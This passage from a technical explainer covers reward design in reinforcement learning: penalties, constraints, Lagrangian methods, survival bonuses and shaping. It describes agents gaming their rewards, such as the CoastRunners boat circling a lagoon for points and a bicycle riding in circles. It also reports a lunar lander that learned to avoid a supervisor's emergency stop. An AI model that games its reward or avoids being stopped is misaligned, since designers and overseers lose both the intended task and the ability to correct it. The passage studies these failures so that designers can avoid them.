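| Negative, constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Mixed sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

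With positive rewards, the agents almost never succeeded, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. With a constant negative reward of about −0.69 per step, they solved the empty room every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing reward. They did this even though the constant contained no information about what the expert did. Agents trained with the same constant did much worse in tasks where failure also ended the episode. Those that had to open the red door tended to open the nearest one. Their success rate is 38% in the paper's results table but 25% in its text. Picking one of four doors at random would give 25%.

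A short calculation shows why positive rewards lead to looping. Suppose the agent earns R for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, it can finish and collect R. Or it can alternate between a wrong move and a right one, which earns

0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

Looping is at least as good as finishing once γ reaches about 0.618. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 4.7 times as much.

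The mixed-sign reward, log D − log(1 − D), is negative for actions that the discriminator rates as probably not the expert's. If a wrong move earns −R, the same loop returns −R/(1 + γ), which is always worse than finishing. This argument assumes a perfect discriminator. Three seeds per setting are too few to judge small differences such as 97% against 93%, but the gap between positive and negative rewards is far too large to be due to chance.

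Another remedy, from the earlier method Discriminator-Actor-Critic, is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. Jena and colleagues argue that the method did poorly in the last three worlds because it doesn't distinguish success from failure once the episode has ended.

Different implementations of the same algorithm can have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced two simple tests to detect such biases. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at once. The imitation learners had to work out the right behaviour from demonstrations by an optimal expert.

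Over 15 seeds, two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third implementation succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Freire and colleagues trace such biases to programs that give terminal states a value of zero. Zero is correct when a designer has specified the rewards and they stop at the end of the episode. But a learned reward has no natural zero point, so the sign of its formula determines whether ending the episode looks good or bad. An algorithm can then score well on a benchmark just because its bias suits the task.

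### Survival bonuses

When a walking robot's episode ends early, it is usually because the robot fell. The robot is typically rewarded for forward speed and penalized for effort, collisions and joint strain. If it can't yet walk, it may collect mostly penalties, and then falling quickly gives it a higher total reward than staying up. Designers therefore often add a survival bonus, a constant reward for every time step the robot is still upright.

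Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker. They trained it ten times with each value and tested all the policies without the bonus so that the scores were comparable. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the walker fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 it learned to balance without ever taking a step. The experiment covers only one walker and one learning algorithm, and 1 was already the simulator's default, so the other reward terms may have suited that value.

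Wandering for ever is the cart's best policy at +1 per move, but standing still is not the walker's best policy, because a walker that moved forward without falling would collect both the bonus and the reward for speed. Reda and colleagues describe standing still as a local minimum, a policy that small changes make worse even though a better one exists. An untrained walker's first steps often end in a fall, and a bigger bonus increases the reward lost with each fall. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes similar behaviour in a one-legged hopping robot trained without discounting, which learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying alive.

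Survival bonuses are still in use. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained walking controllers for three humanoid robots, Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1 and Atlas D1 and Unitree's G1. Their reward includes a constant 30 per step for survival, compared with at most 5 each for following the commanded speed and turning rate. An episode ends early if, for example, the torso drops below half a metre or the feet collide. Zhang and colleagues say the bonus discourages early endings and keeps the total reward positive.

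The bonus for staying up is three times as large as everything else the robot can earn in this task, but it doesn't favor standing still over walking. Walking well doesn't end the episode, so a robot that walks and one that stands both collect 30 per step for as long as they stay up, and only the other reward terms differ between them. The bonus does affect how much risk is worth taking. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a fall can lose the robot up to 30/(1 − 0.99) = 3,000 in future bonuses, so the robot should give up some accuracy for a small reduction in the chance of falling. The designer may want that trade-off for an expensive machine that works near people.

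### True ends and time limits

Most training programs also stop a run after a fixed number of steps, often just to restart the agent somewhere else. *Gymnasium* calls this truncation and uses termination only for reaching a terminal state. A terminal state has a value of 0, and potential-based shaping likewise requires its potential to be 0. When a run is truncated, the agent could have continued, so the learning algorithm should use its estimate of the last state's value instead of 0.

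In temporal-difference learning, the target for the last step is r after a true end and r + γV(s′) after a cut-off. Suppose the cart earns −1 per move and is still wandering when the program cuts off the run. With γ = 0.9, wandering is worth −10, so the correct target for the last step is −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. A learner that treats the cut-off as a true end uses −1 instead. Mixing such targets with correct ones makes wandering look better than it is. If each move earned +1, the same mistake would make wandering look worse than it is.

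Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on the hopping robot. The robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Reda and colleagues later found that the correction significantly improved results with a different learning algorithm, especially for a four-legged robot and a simulated cheetah, which often reached the time limit.

The same care is needed when a person stops the run. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert model stands in for a human supervisor with an emergency stop. In one experiment on a simulated lunar lander, the penalty for being stopped was zero, so further training should not have changed the lander's original policy. But the program recorded each stop as a true end of the episode, which meant the lander lost all later rewards. It learned to avoid being stopped and became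 worse at landing. The paper's remedy is to treat the stop as a truncation and apply any penalty for it separately.

Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a game with a final whistle. The run then really ends at the limit, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but the agent can't do this without knowing when that moment is. Given the remaining time in a 300-step task, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This makes sense if only the distance covered in 300 steps counts, but a robot that has to keep going would fall over.

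A designer can also penalize running out of time as a failure. *RUBAS* (2026) does this when training language-model agents to act safely. An agent that reaches its limit on the amount of text before finishing gets a fixed reward of −0.5. Otherwise it gets a score from a rubric, minus 0.6 if its final response leaves out the reasoning. As with the cart's penalty for falling, the size of the penalty matters, because a finished response without reasoning gets a lower reward than an unfinished one if its rubric score is below 0.1.

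## Penalty terms in place of constraints

Most engineering problems come with limits. A road authority wants its bridges in good condition without exceeding its yearly budget, and a walking robot has to keep its motors below their rated torque. Formally, the task is to minimise J subject to these limits, but the designer usually subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation instead. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes two projects that planned bridge maintenance this way, one of them for 200 bridges. According to the paper, the approach is easy to implement, but the learned policy can still overspend if the designer doesn't tune the penalty carefully.

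### Squared, absolute-value and linear penalties

A one-variable problem shows what a penalty does to the solution. Suppose we want to minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1. The solution is x = 1, because x² increases as x rises above 1.

One option is to drop the limit and penalise the squared shortfall. For x below 1, the new objective is

x² + μ(1 − x)²

where μ is the penalty weight. The slope is zero when 2x = 2μ(1 − x), so the minimum is at x = μ/(1 + μ). An absolute-value penalty adds μ(1 − x) below the limit and nothing above it. Its minimum is at μ/2 while μ is below 2, and at exactly 1 for every larger μ. A linear penalty adds μ(1 − x) on both sides of the limit, which makes it a bonus when x is above 1. Its minimum is always at μ/2.

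| Weight μ | x with squared penalty | x with absolute-value penalty | x with linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1 | 50 |

With the squared penalty, the solution always violates the limit a little. Just below x = 1 the penalty is almost flat, while x² still falls by about 2 per unit as x decreases, so a small violation lowers the total. The absolute-value penalty keeps its full slope up to the limit, so when μ is at least 2, a violation adds at least as much penalty as it takes off x². This threshold of 2 is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the minimum cost rises as the limit tightens. For instance, moving the limit from 1 to 1.01 raises the minimum from 1 to 1.0201.

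A penalty is called exact if it can give the exact constrained solution at a finite weight. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* shows that, for absolute-value penalties under standard conditions, the constrained solution is a local minimum of the penalised problem whenever the weight exceeds the largest multiplier. Too small a weight can allow constraint violations or even leave the penalised cost with no lower bound. In one of the chapter's examples, the cost has no lower bound for any weight below 10, although the original problem has a unique solution.

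Very large weights can slow learning. At μ = 100, the squared-penalty objective curves 101 times as sharply below the limit as above it, so a step size small enough for the steep side makes slow progress on the flatter side. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, warns that large weights can also make the policy too cautious and the learning signal noisier. For example, a penalty of 1,000 for something that happens in 1% of runs averages 10 per run, but its standard deviation is almost 100.

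### When no weight works

In reinforcement learning, the penalty is usually linear, even if the designer doesn't think of it that way. If the agent loses w for every violation, then on average it minimises

J + wV

where V is the average number of violations per run. The limit on V appears nowhere in this formula. That does no harm if the limit is zero, because V can't go below zero and the linear penalty is then the same as the absolute-value one. This is why a large enough charge kept the cart off the ledge. If the limit is above zero, the agent may ignore it or do far more than it requires.

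Suppose an agent can choose between three policies, and violations may occur in at most 60% of runs.

| Policy | Cost | Violation rate | Total at w = 8 | Total at w = 9 | Total at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Of the three options, B meets the limit at the lowest cost. It does at least as well as A only if w is at most 8, and at least as well as C only if w is at least 10, so the agent won't choose B at any weight. As w passes 9, the agent switches from C, which violates the limit in every run, to A, which never violates it and has a cost of 10. If B had a cost of 5 instead of 6, the agent would choose it at any weight between 8 and 10.

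A weighted sum cannot select B because B lies above the straight line between A and C, which passes through a cost of 5.5 at a violation rate of 0.5. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) explains that a weighted sum can only find trade-offs on the lower edge of the set's convex hull. It proves that the same thing happens in the smooth problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. Every weight below 1 gives the solution that ignores the limit, and every weight above 1 pushes sin x to 0. In convex problems, such as the one with x², a suitable weight exists.

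An agent that may randomise can do better than B. If it uses C in 60% of runs and A in the other 40%, it meets the limit exactly, at an average cost of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. But no fixed weight can make the agent prefer this mixture to all other options either. At w = 9, A, C and every mixture of the two have the same total of 10. Similarly, the cart starting from cell 2 always falls if the charge is below 0.9 and never falls if it is above 0.9, so no charge will reliably make it fall in one run out of five.

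### Several costs in one reward

When there are several side costs, the designer has to choose their weights together. Each weight converts units, such as radians or newton-metres, and sets a priority, so it can only be interpreted together with the scale of its term. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent explores a grid with holes. When the researchers reduced the cost of stepping into a hole, they needed a larger penalty weight to get similar behaviour.

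The learning algorithm can also change the terms' effective weights without the designer noticing. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, samples several attempts at the same task and scores each by how many standard deviations it lies from the group's average. If the designer adds up the terms before this normalisation, each term's influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation. For example, when two equally weighted violations occur in 50% and 1% of attempts, their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so the more common one has about five times the influence.

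Raising one weight also changes the standard deviation of the total, which changes the influence of every other term. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this by normalising each term separately before applying the weights. In their driving experiments, this gave a better overall score under all three weighting schemes they tried.

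### Constrained Markov decision processes

Theorists call the usual model of states, actions and rewards a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more further costs, each with its own limit. The problem is then to find the policy that

minimises J(π) subject to V₁(π) ≤ d₁, V₂(π) ≤ d₂ and so on

where V₁ is the expected total of the first side cost and d₁ is its limit. The designer now states the limits directly, in their own units.

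The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains how CMDPs differ from ordinary MDPs, drawing largely on a book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. In a CMDP, the best policy may have to randomise, though with n constraints it needs to do so in at most n states. It may also depend on where runs start. A linear program can solve a small, fully known CMDP. Ruling out randomisation makes the problem harder, since even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

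The post also acknowledges that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomised policies. They will ask who is accountable for a self-driving car's random choice, and why the car did one thing yesterday and another today.

A CMDP limits an average, which may not be what the designer wants. The mixture of A and C meets its limit even though 60% of runs contain a violation. In a simulated driving task reported in *Saute RL* (2022), a standard constrained method averaged a safety cost of 16.65 during training, but one run in ten exceeded 51. An agent trained without a constraint had similar figures, 19.88 and 52. The paper's method, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, averaged 0.22, and at least 99% of its runs had no safety cost. The remaining budget plays the same role as the running peak did for the electricity customer.

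### Adjusting the weight during training

The most common way to solve a CMDP with a neural network is the Lagrangian method. It keeps the weighted penalty but adjusts the weight, now written λ, as training goes on. With one limit d, the method works with the function

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ[V(π) − d]

The policy tries to make L small, while λ moves in the direction that makes it large. In practice, training repeats these steps:

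1. Run the current policy and record its task cost and its violations separately.
2. Update the policy to reduce J + λV, as with an ordinary penalty.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η[V − d]), where η is a step size.

λ rises when violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violation. An existing program needs little change, because the learning algorithm only has to combine an estimate of reward with an estimate of violations, using the current λ.

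The three policies show both why this works and what goes wrong. Suppose the limit is 0.6, η = 10, λ starts at 0, and the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. The agent first uses C, whose violation rate of 1 raises λ by 4 each round until it reaches 12. At 12 the agent prefers A, whose violation rate of 0 lowers λ by 6. From there λ repeats the cycle 12, 6, 10, 4, 8. In each cycle the agent uses C three times and A twice, so its average violation rate is 0.6 and its average cost is 4.6. These averages match the best mixture, but no single round produces that mixture. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either C, which always violates the constraint, or A, which costs 10.

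A neural network changes more gradually than this, but oscillation is a well-known problem in practice too. The usual advice is to change λ more slowly than the policy, and a 2005 result by Vivek Borkar guarantees that λ then converges to its correct value. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* recommends the opposite, changing the policy slowly and λ quickly, because only the slower of the two settles down. This is consistent with Borkar's result, since the agent is still indifferent between A and C after λ has settled at 9. The recommended approach worked in a simulation with one state and two actions, though with some oscillation and slow convergence, and the post's author had not seen a complete proof.

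Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the oscillation as a control problem. In the standard update, λ is a running sum of how far past violations were above or below the limit. It therefore keeps rising until violations drop below the limit, and by then it is too high. Stooke et al. add a term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to its rate of change, as in an industrial PID controller. They report better performance on Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this method and the standard update, even after considerable tuning. New controllers for λ were still appearing in 2026, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability "a broadly recognized challenge"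 even with a single multiplier.

Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian method, combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. In the problem with x², the objective below the limit becomes x² + λ(1 − x) + μ(1 − x)², and each round raises λ by 2μ(1 − x). With μ fixed at 10 and λ starting at 0, the first three rounds give x = 0.909, 0.992 and 0.999. The second value is closer to the limit than the squared penalty alone gets with a weight of 100.

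### Experiments with fixed and adjusted weights

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison, in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using eight simulated tasks. In four, a small robot moves around a plane and has to avoid certain areas or objects, and in the others a simulated body has to run as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. For each task they trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, and used the results to choose the best fixed weight for each of two limits. They then compared these weights with the standard Lagrangian update and with a version of Stooke and colleagues' controller that leaves out the rate-of-change term.

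That makes 16 combinations of task and limit. The table shows how often each method's average violation cost met the limit, and how often the method had the highest return among the methods that met it.

| Method | Met the limit | Best return within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Standard Lagrangian update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| Controller-based update | 9 of 16 | 6 |

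No method met the limit in the remaining combination. The standard update never exceeded a limit by more than 11%, but the controller-based update once produced a violation cost nearly three times the limit. The fixed weight was sometimes far too strict. On a four-legged running task with a limit of 25, it had an average violation cost of 0.52 and a return of −2,602, while both methods that adjust the weight had returns above 3,300.

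Adjusting the weight did better on these counts, but not by enough to show that it is the better approach. Results varied widely between runs, and Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best. They tested only one setting of the controller. The fixed weights came from smoothed curves, which may explain some of the misses. Still, finding those weights took 250 training runs per task, and the best weight differed between tasks and between limits on the same task. Spoor and colleagues also ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. This works for the squared penalty in the x² problem, where a weight of 10 and a limit of 1.1 give x = 1 exactly.

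Girgis and colleagues tested the idea on a larger model, training a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path in recorded traffic scenes. They turned three requirements, including avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the drivable area, into constraints with a target of 99%. The table shows results on real scenes, with each reward term normalised separately.

| Training | Stayed on drivable area | Progress along route | Overall score |
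|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Hand-chosen fixed weights | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Adjusted weights | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the car made more progress but left the road more often than before training, even when staying on the road had 80% of the total weight. With adjusted weights, it lost some progress but complied much more often, though still well short of 99% of the time. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a better set may exist. The overall score is also zero for any scene with a serious violation, which favours a method that targets violations directly. Using that score as the reward gave only 0.612, which Girgis and colleagues attribute to the reward providing no useful learning signal when it drops to zero.

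Ramirez and colleagues tested how hard each method is to tune, using a small classification task instead of reinforcement learning. The model had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights, and none brought the average within a percentage point of that target. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for λ, 15 hit the target. Accuracy in those runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that met the requirement most closely. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a penalty weight that hits the target.

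For legged robots, the main benefit of constraints may be less work for the engineer. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, say that such projects often have ten or more reward terms, which engineers spend months tuning. They replaced most of these terms with constraints such as joint limits, some of which a program can read from the robot's description file. They enforced the constraints with a barrier, a penalty that rises without bound as the policy approaches a limit from the permitted side, rather than with a Lagrangian method. An untrained robot breaks many limits, so they relaxed the limits at first to match its current performance. Their controllers worked on six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with three reward terms, and they had to change only one coefficient between robots.

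Another approach is to give each violation a chance of ending the episode. *CaT* (2024) trained a legged robot this way to cross obstacles, but found that learning failed completely if it enforced the constraints too strictly. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) identifies a problem similar to the one in the cart example. The method multiplies both rewards and penalties by one minus the probability of termination. With a termination probability of 0.8, a penalty of 5 for rough movement shrinks to 1, so the robot can reduce that penalty by breaking a limit. The paper therefore makes every reward term non-negative and rewards smooth movement instead of penalising rough movement.

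### When a plain penalty is enough

A fixed penalty works with any learning algorithm and needs new code only for the reward. The reward also stays the same throughout training, whereas a Lagrangian method changes λ as the agent learns, which makes the agent's value estimates out of date. With a Lagrangian method, the designer still has to choose a starting value and a step size for λ. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, warns that results are sensitive to both. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward. *GUARD* (2023), which compared safe-learning algorithms on several types of robot, found that Lagrangian methods were the most effective at safety overall but struggled to learn the task with robot arms.

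Sometimes a penalty also describes the problem more accurately than a constraint. If a contract charges 500 euros for each late delivery, the weight is 500 euros, and the agent should deliver late whenever that saves more. A strict limit on lateness would make it miss such savings. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue strongly for constraints, accept penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold, such as smooth movement.

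They object to using penalties for requirements that nobody is supposed to trade away. Lowering a penalty's weight relaxes such a requirement, as raising its limit would, but it looks like routine tuning. A designer who uses a fixed penalty can guard against this by writing down the limit as well as the weight. Training with a few different weights also helps show whether the penalty can hold the violation rate at the limit. If the rate jumps from well above the limit to zero between two nearby weights, as it does between C and A, there may be no weight that produces a rate in between.

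## Added rewards that change the best behaviour

Unlike a penalty for violations, which is meant to change the best policy, a shaping term F is meant to leave it unchanged. But the agent maximises R + F, where R is the task reward, and a policy that is optimal for this sum may do badly on R alone. Wiewiora (2003) warns in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that arbitrary shaping rewards can distract a learner, so that it settles on the wrong policy for the original task.

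### A bonus for moving right

With the penalty of 10 for falling, docking is the cart's best policy from every cell. Suppose the designer wants the cart to find the dock sooner and adds a bonus of b for each move to the right. A move to the left earns no bonus and has no penalty beyond the usual unit of energy.

Docking from cell 2 takes three moves to the right, each worth b − 1, so it returns 2.71(b − 1). The cart can also go to cell 4, step back to cell 3 and shuttle between the two for ever. It then collects the bonus on its first two moves and on every second move after that, which gives

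b(1 + 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) − 10 ≈ 5.737b − 10

| Bonus b | Docking | Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.71 | −10 |
| 1 | 0 | −4.26 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 7.21 |

The row for b = 0 gives the true returns. At b = 3 the cart does best by shuttling, although its true return is then −10, the same as wandering forever without a bonus.

The two returns are equal when 2.71(b − 1) = 5.737b − 10, which gives b ≈ 2.41. Any smaller bonus is harmless, because docking remains the best policy from every cell. The same calculation for other discount factors above about 0.618 puts the threshold at

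b = γ(1 + γ)/(γ² + γ − 1)

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 2.03, and it approaches 2 as γ approaches 1, since a trip back and forth uses 2 units of energy and earns one bonus. A bonus of 2.2 is therefore safe at γ = 0.9 but not at 0.99. A designer who raises γ to stop the agent postponing its costs may make a safe bonus harmful.

A reward for docking also moves the threshold. At b = 3 and γ = 0.9, any docking reward above 2.21 makes docking the best policy again, but at γ = 0.99 the reward has to be above 47. Without discounting, no docking reward is large enough. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows this with a bicycle that loses 1 per move and receives 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, one move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle always gains by making another such trip before it finishes.

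Working out the threshold for the cart required a map of the corridor and the most rewarding loop in it. Designers who use reinforcement learning usually have neither. In practice, they can lower the weight of the bonus until the bad behaviour disappears. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues caution in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that this can make the bonus less useful and doesn't in general guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

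### Telling a changed optimum from unfinished learning

At b = 3, shuttling is the best behaviour under the cart's reward, so more training will only make the cart shuttle more reliably, and a better algorithm will only get it there sooner. The two-legged walker in the experiments by Reda and colleagues had a different problem. It stood still to collect its survival bonus but would have earned more by walking, so its training had not reached the best policy.

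The two failures look alike, but the designer can often tell them apart by taking a run that does the task properly, perhaps one steered by hand, and computing its return under R + F. If the agent's own behaviour has a higher return, as with 7.21 against 5.42, the problem is the reward. If the hand-steered run has a higher return, the agent has not yet found the best policy. A clumsy demonstration can mislead, because its return may be lower than the agent's for reasons unrelated to F.

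The comparison also limits the possible harm. Let π be a policy that is optimal for R + F and π* one that is optimal for R. Since π does at least as well as π* on the sum,

task return lost by choosing π ≤ extra shaping reward gained by choosing π

By shuttling, the cart loses 7.29 of task return but gains 17.21 − 8.13 = 9.08 in bonuses. The loss on the task can't exceed the difference between the most and the least that any policy can collect from F, so if that difference is small, the loss is small too.

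### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that the agent at first earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

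Each lap took the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal and then the same distance away. The agent earned reward while approaching the goal and was not penalised for riding away from it, just as the cart loses no bonus when it moves left. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that circles of a certain size are physically very stable on a bicycle, so an agent still learning to balance had a second reason to ride in them.

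In this example, the fault was in the reward for progress, which was added only to guide the agent towards its actual task of reaching the goal.

Later accounts often change the details. *ELLA* (2021), which rewards agents for completing simple instructions on the way to a harder one, has the agent circling the goal instead of the start. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe a bonus for balancing, which could outweigh the reward for arriving if turning towards the goal risked a fall. The problem would then be too large a survival bonus, and penalising movement away from the goal would not fix it.

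### The soccer robot

In Parr's soccer story, a designer wants a robot to score goals and adds a reward for touching the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. It must lose contact before it can earn the reward again, so it alternates between two states, as the cart does. The added reward again causes the problem, since a reward for goals alone would have described the task correctly.

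There is less evidence for this example than for the bicycle. Forbes and colleagues report that a robot actually learned to vibrate, citing a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, while Murphy says only that an agent might learn to do so. None of these accounts gives scores or training details.

A real soccer team from the same period shows one way to avoid the problem. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, used genetic programming, which breeds programs by selection and mutation, to produce a team for the simulator league of the RoboCup robot soccer competition. They gave credit for getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it out of the team's own half, scoring goals and winning, and they weighted each item more heavily than all the lesser ones combined. Once a team had learned to score, the smaller items had no appreciable effect on its fitness.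 The team finished in the middle of the rankings, with 17 teams above it.

The scaling worked because each of the lesser scores had a maximum. The score for kicking ran from 0 to 1 before Andre and Teller divided it by 100. If they had instead given an unlimited bonus of 0.01 per kick, a hundred kicks would have earned as much as a goal worth 1.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

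The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. OpenAI says that no boat could score as much by completing the course normally. By the test above, the agent circled because the reward had changed the best behaviour, not because it had failed to learn.

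But OpenAI had added nothing to the game's score. Its researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed that the score reflected the informal goal of finishing the race. The fault was in the task reward, which was the score itself. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead describes the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description is reasonable if the game's makers placed the targets to lead players around the course.

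The two cases need different repairs. The bicycle's designers can remove the reward for progress and still have a correct, though uninformative, reward for reaching the goal. Removing the targets from CoastRunners would have left the agent with little to learn from, so someone would first have had to write a reward for finishing the race.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a simplified boat race. Eight cells form a square track around a wall, with an arrow in the middle of each side pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 per step and gains 3 whenever it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow. An agent that goes round the track steps alternately onto arrows and corners, so its rewards are 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. An agent that repeatedly steps clockwise onto one arrow and then back off it gets the same rewards. Going round the track is still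 optimal at any discount factor, but so is stepping back and forth, which never completes a lap.

The environment also has a hidden performance function, which the agent never sees and the researchers use to judge the result. For this track, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained ten well-behaved agents on the hidden performance function, because agents that learn from the visible reward discover the exploit by themselves.

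### Loops and one-time detours

In all these cases the agent can return to an earlier situation with a net gain in reward. A designer can check for this by adding up the rewards around a loop. For the cart, one move right and one move left earn b − 2 in total, so the agent gains by moving back and forth if b is greater than 2. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) calls such loops positive circuits and regards them as inherent to reward shaping, whatever the source of the rewards. A human trainer who praises each step towards a goal can create one too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related danger in rewards learned from people, whose feedback may reflect how to reach a goal as well as the goal itself.

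For tasks without discounting, Parr proposes that the shaping rewards around every loop should sum to zero. The cart's designer could achieve this by subtracting b from the reward for each move left. Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards based on differences in a potential function, extends the idea to discounted tasks.

Rewarding a position instead of a movement can make the problem worse, because the agent doesn't have to leave and come back to collect more reward. *Dejavu* (2025), on robots that learn from stored experience, considers rewarding a robot when its camera view resembles the next frame of an earlier successful run. The paper warns that the robot could find a similar-looking pose and keep "vibrating in place". Its solution includes a reward for getting closer to the target frame, with no deduction for moving away. On its own, this reward would have the same flaw as the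 bicycle's, but another part of the design favours reaching the frame quickly.

Removing the loops is not always enough, because a bonus that the agent can collect only once may still be worth a detour. Suppose the cart earns a bonus for its first visit to cell 1. Going there before docking takes five moves and costs 4.10, while the direct route costs 2.71, so the detour is better if the bonus is above 1.39.

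*ELLA* deals with both problems by giving the bonus a weight so low that any run that fails the task has a lower return than a run under the original optimal policy. If the bonus is then too small to learn from, the designer can multiply the bonus and the task reward by the same number.

### Exploration bonuses

Designers often reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, hoping it will find the goal. Forbes and colleagues tested such a bonus in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. Each time the agent visited a cell, it also received α/n, where n was the number of visits to that cell so far in the episode, counted separately with and without the key.

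The bonus shrinks, so the agent has less and less reason to stay, but it may still delay reaching the goal. Right beside the goal, waiting one step loses 1 − γ through discounting and gains a bonus of α/(n + 1). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, the agent loses 0.01 by waiting and gains at most 0.0025. With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.02, it loses 0.005 and gains 0.01 the first time.

The results fit this calculation. In the first setting, trained agents needed 37.3 steps on average with the bonus and 35.9 without it. In the second, agents with the bonus needed 60.5 steps. The two settings differ in both the discount factor and the bonus, so a fairer comparison is with other agents in the second setting. There, agents trained with three of the six potential-based versions of the bonus needed only 36 to 38 steps. Agents trained with a fourth version needed 52, and those trained with the other two failed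 to learn the task.

Agents with no bonus also failed in the second setting, using almost all of the 640 steps allowed. A bonus that changes the best policy can therefore still be better than none. An agent that takes longer than necessary to reach the goal is more useful than one that never reaches it, provided the designer knows about the delay and can correct it.

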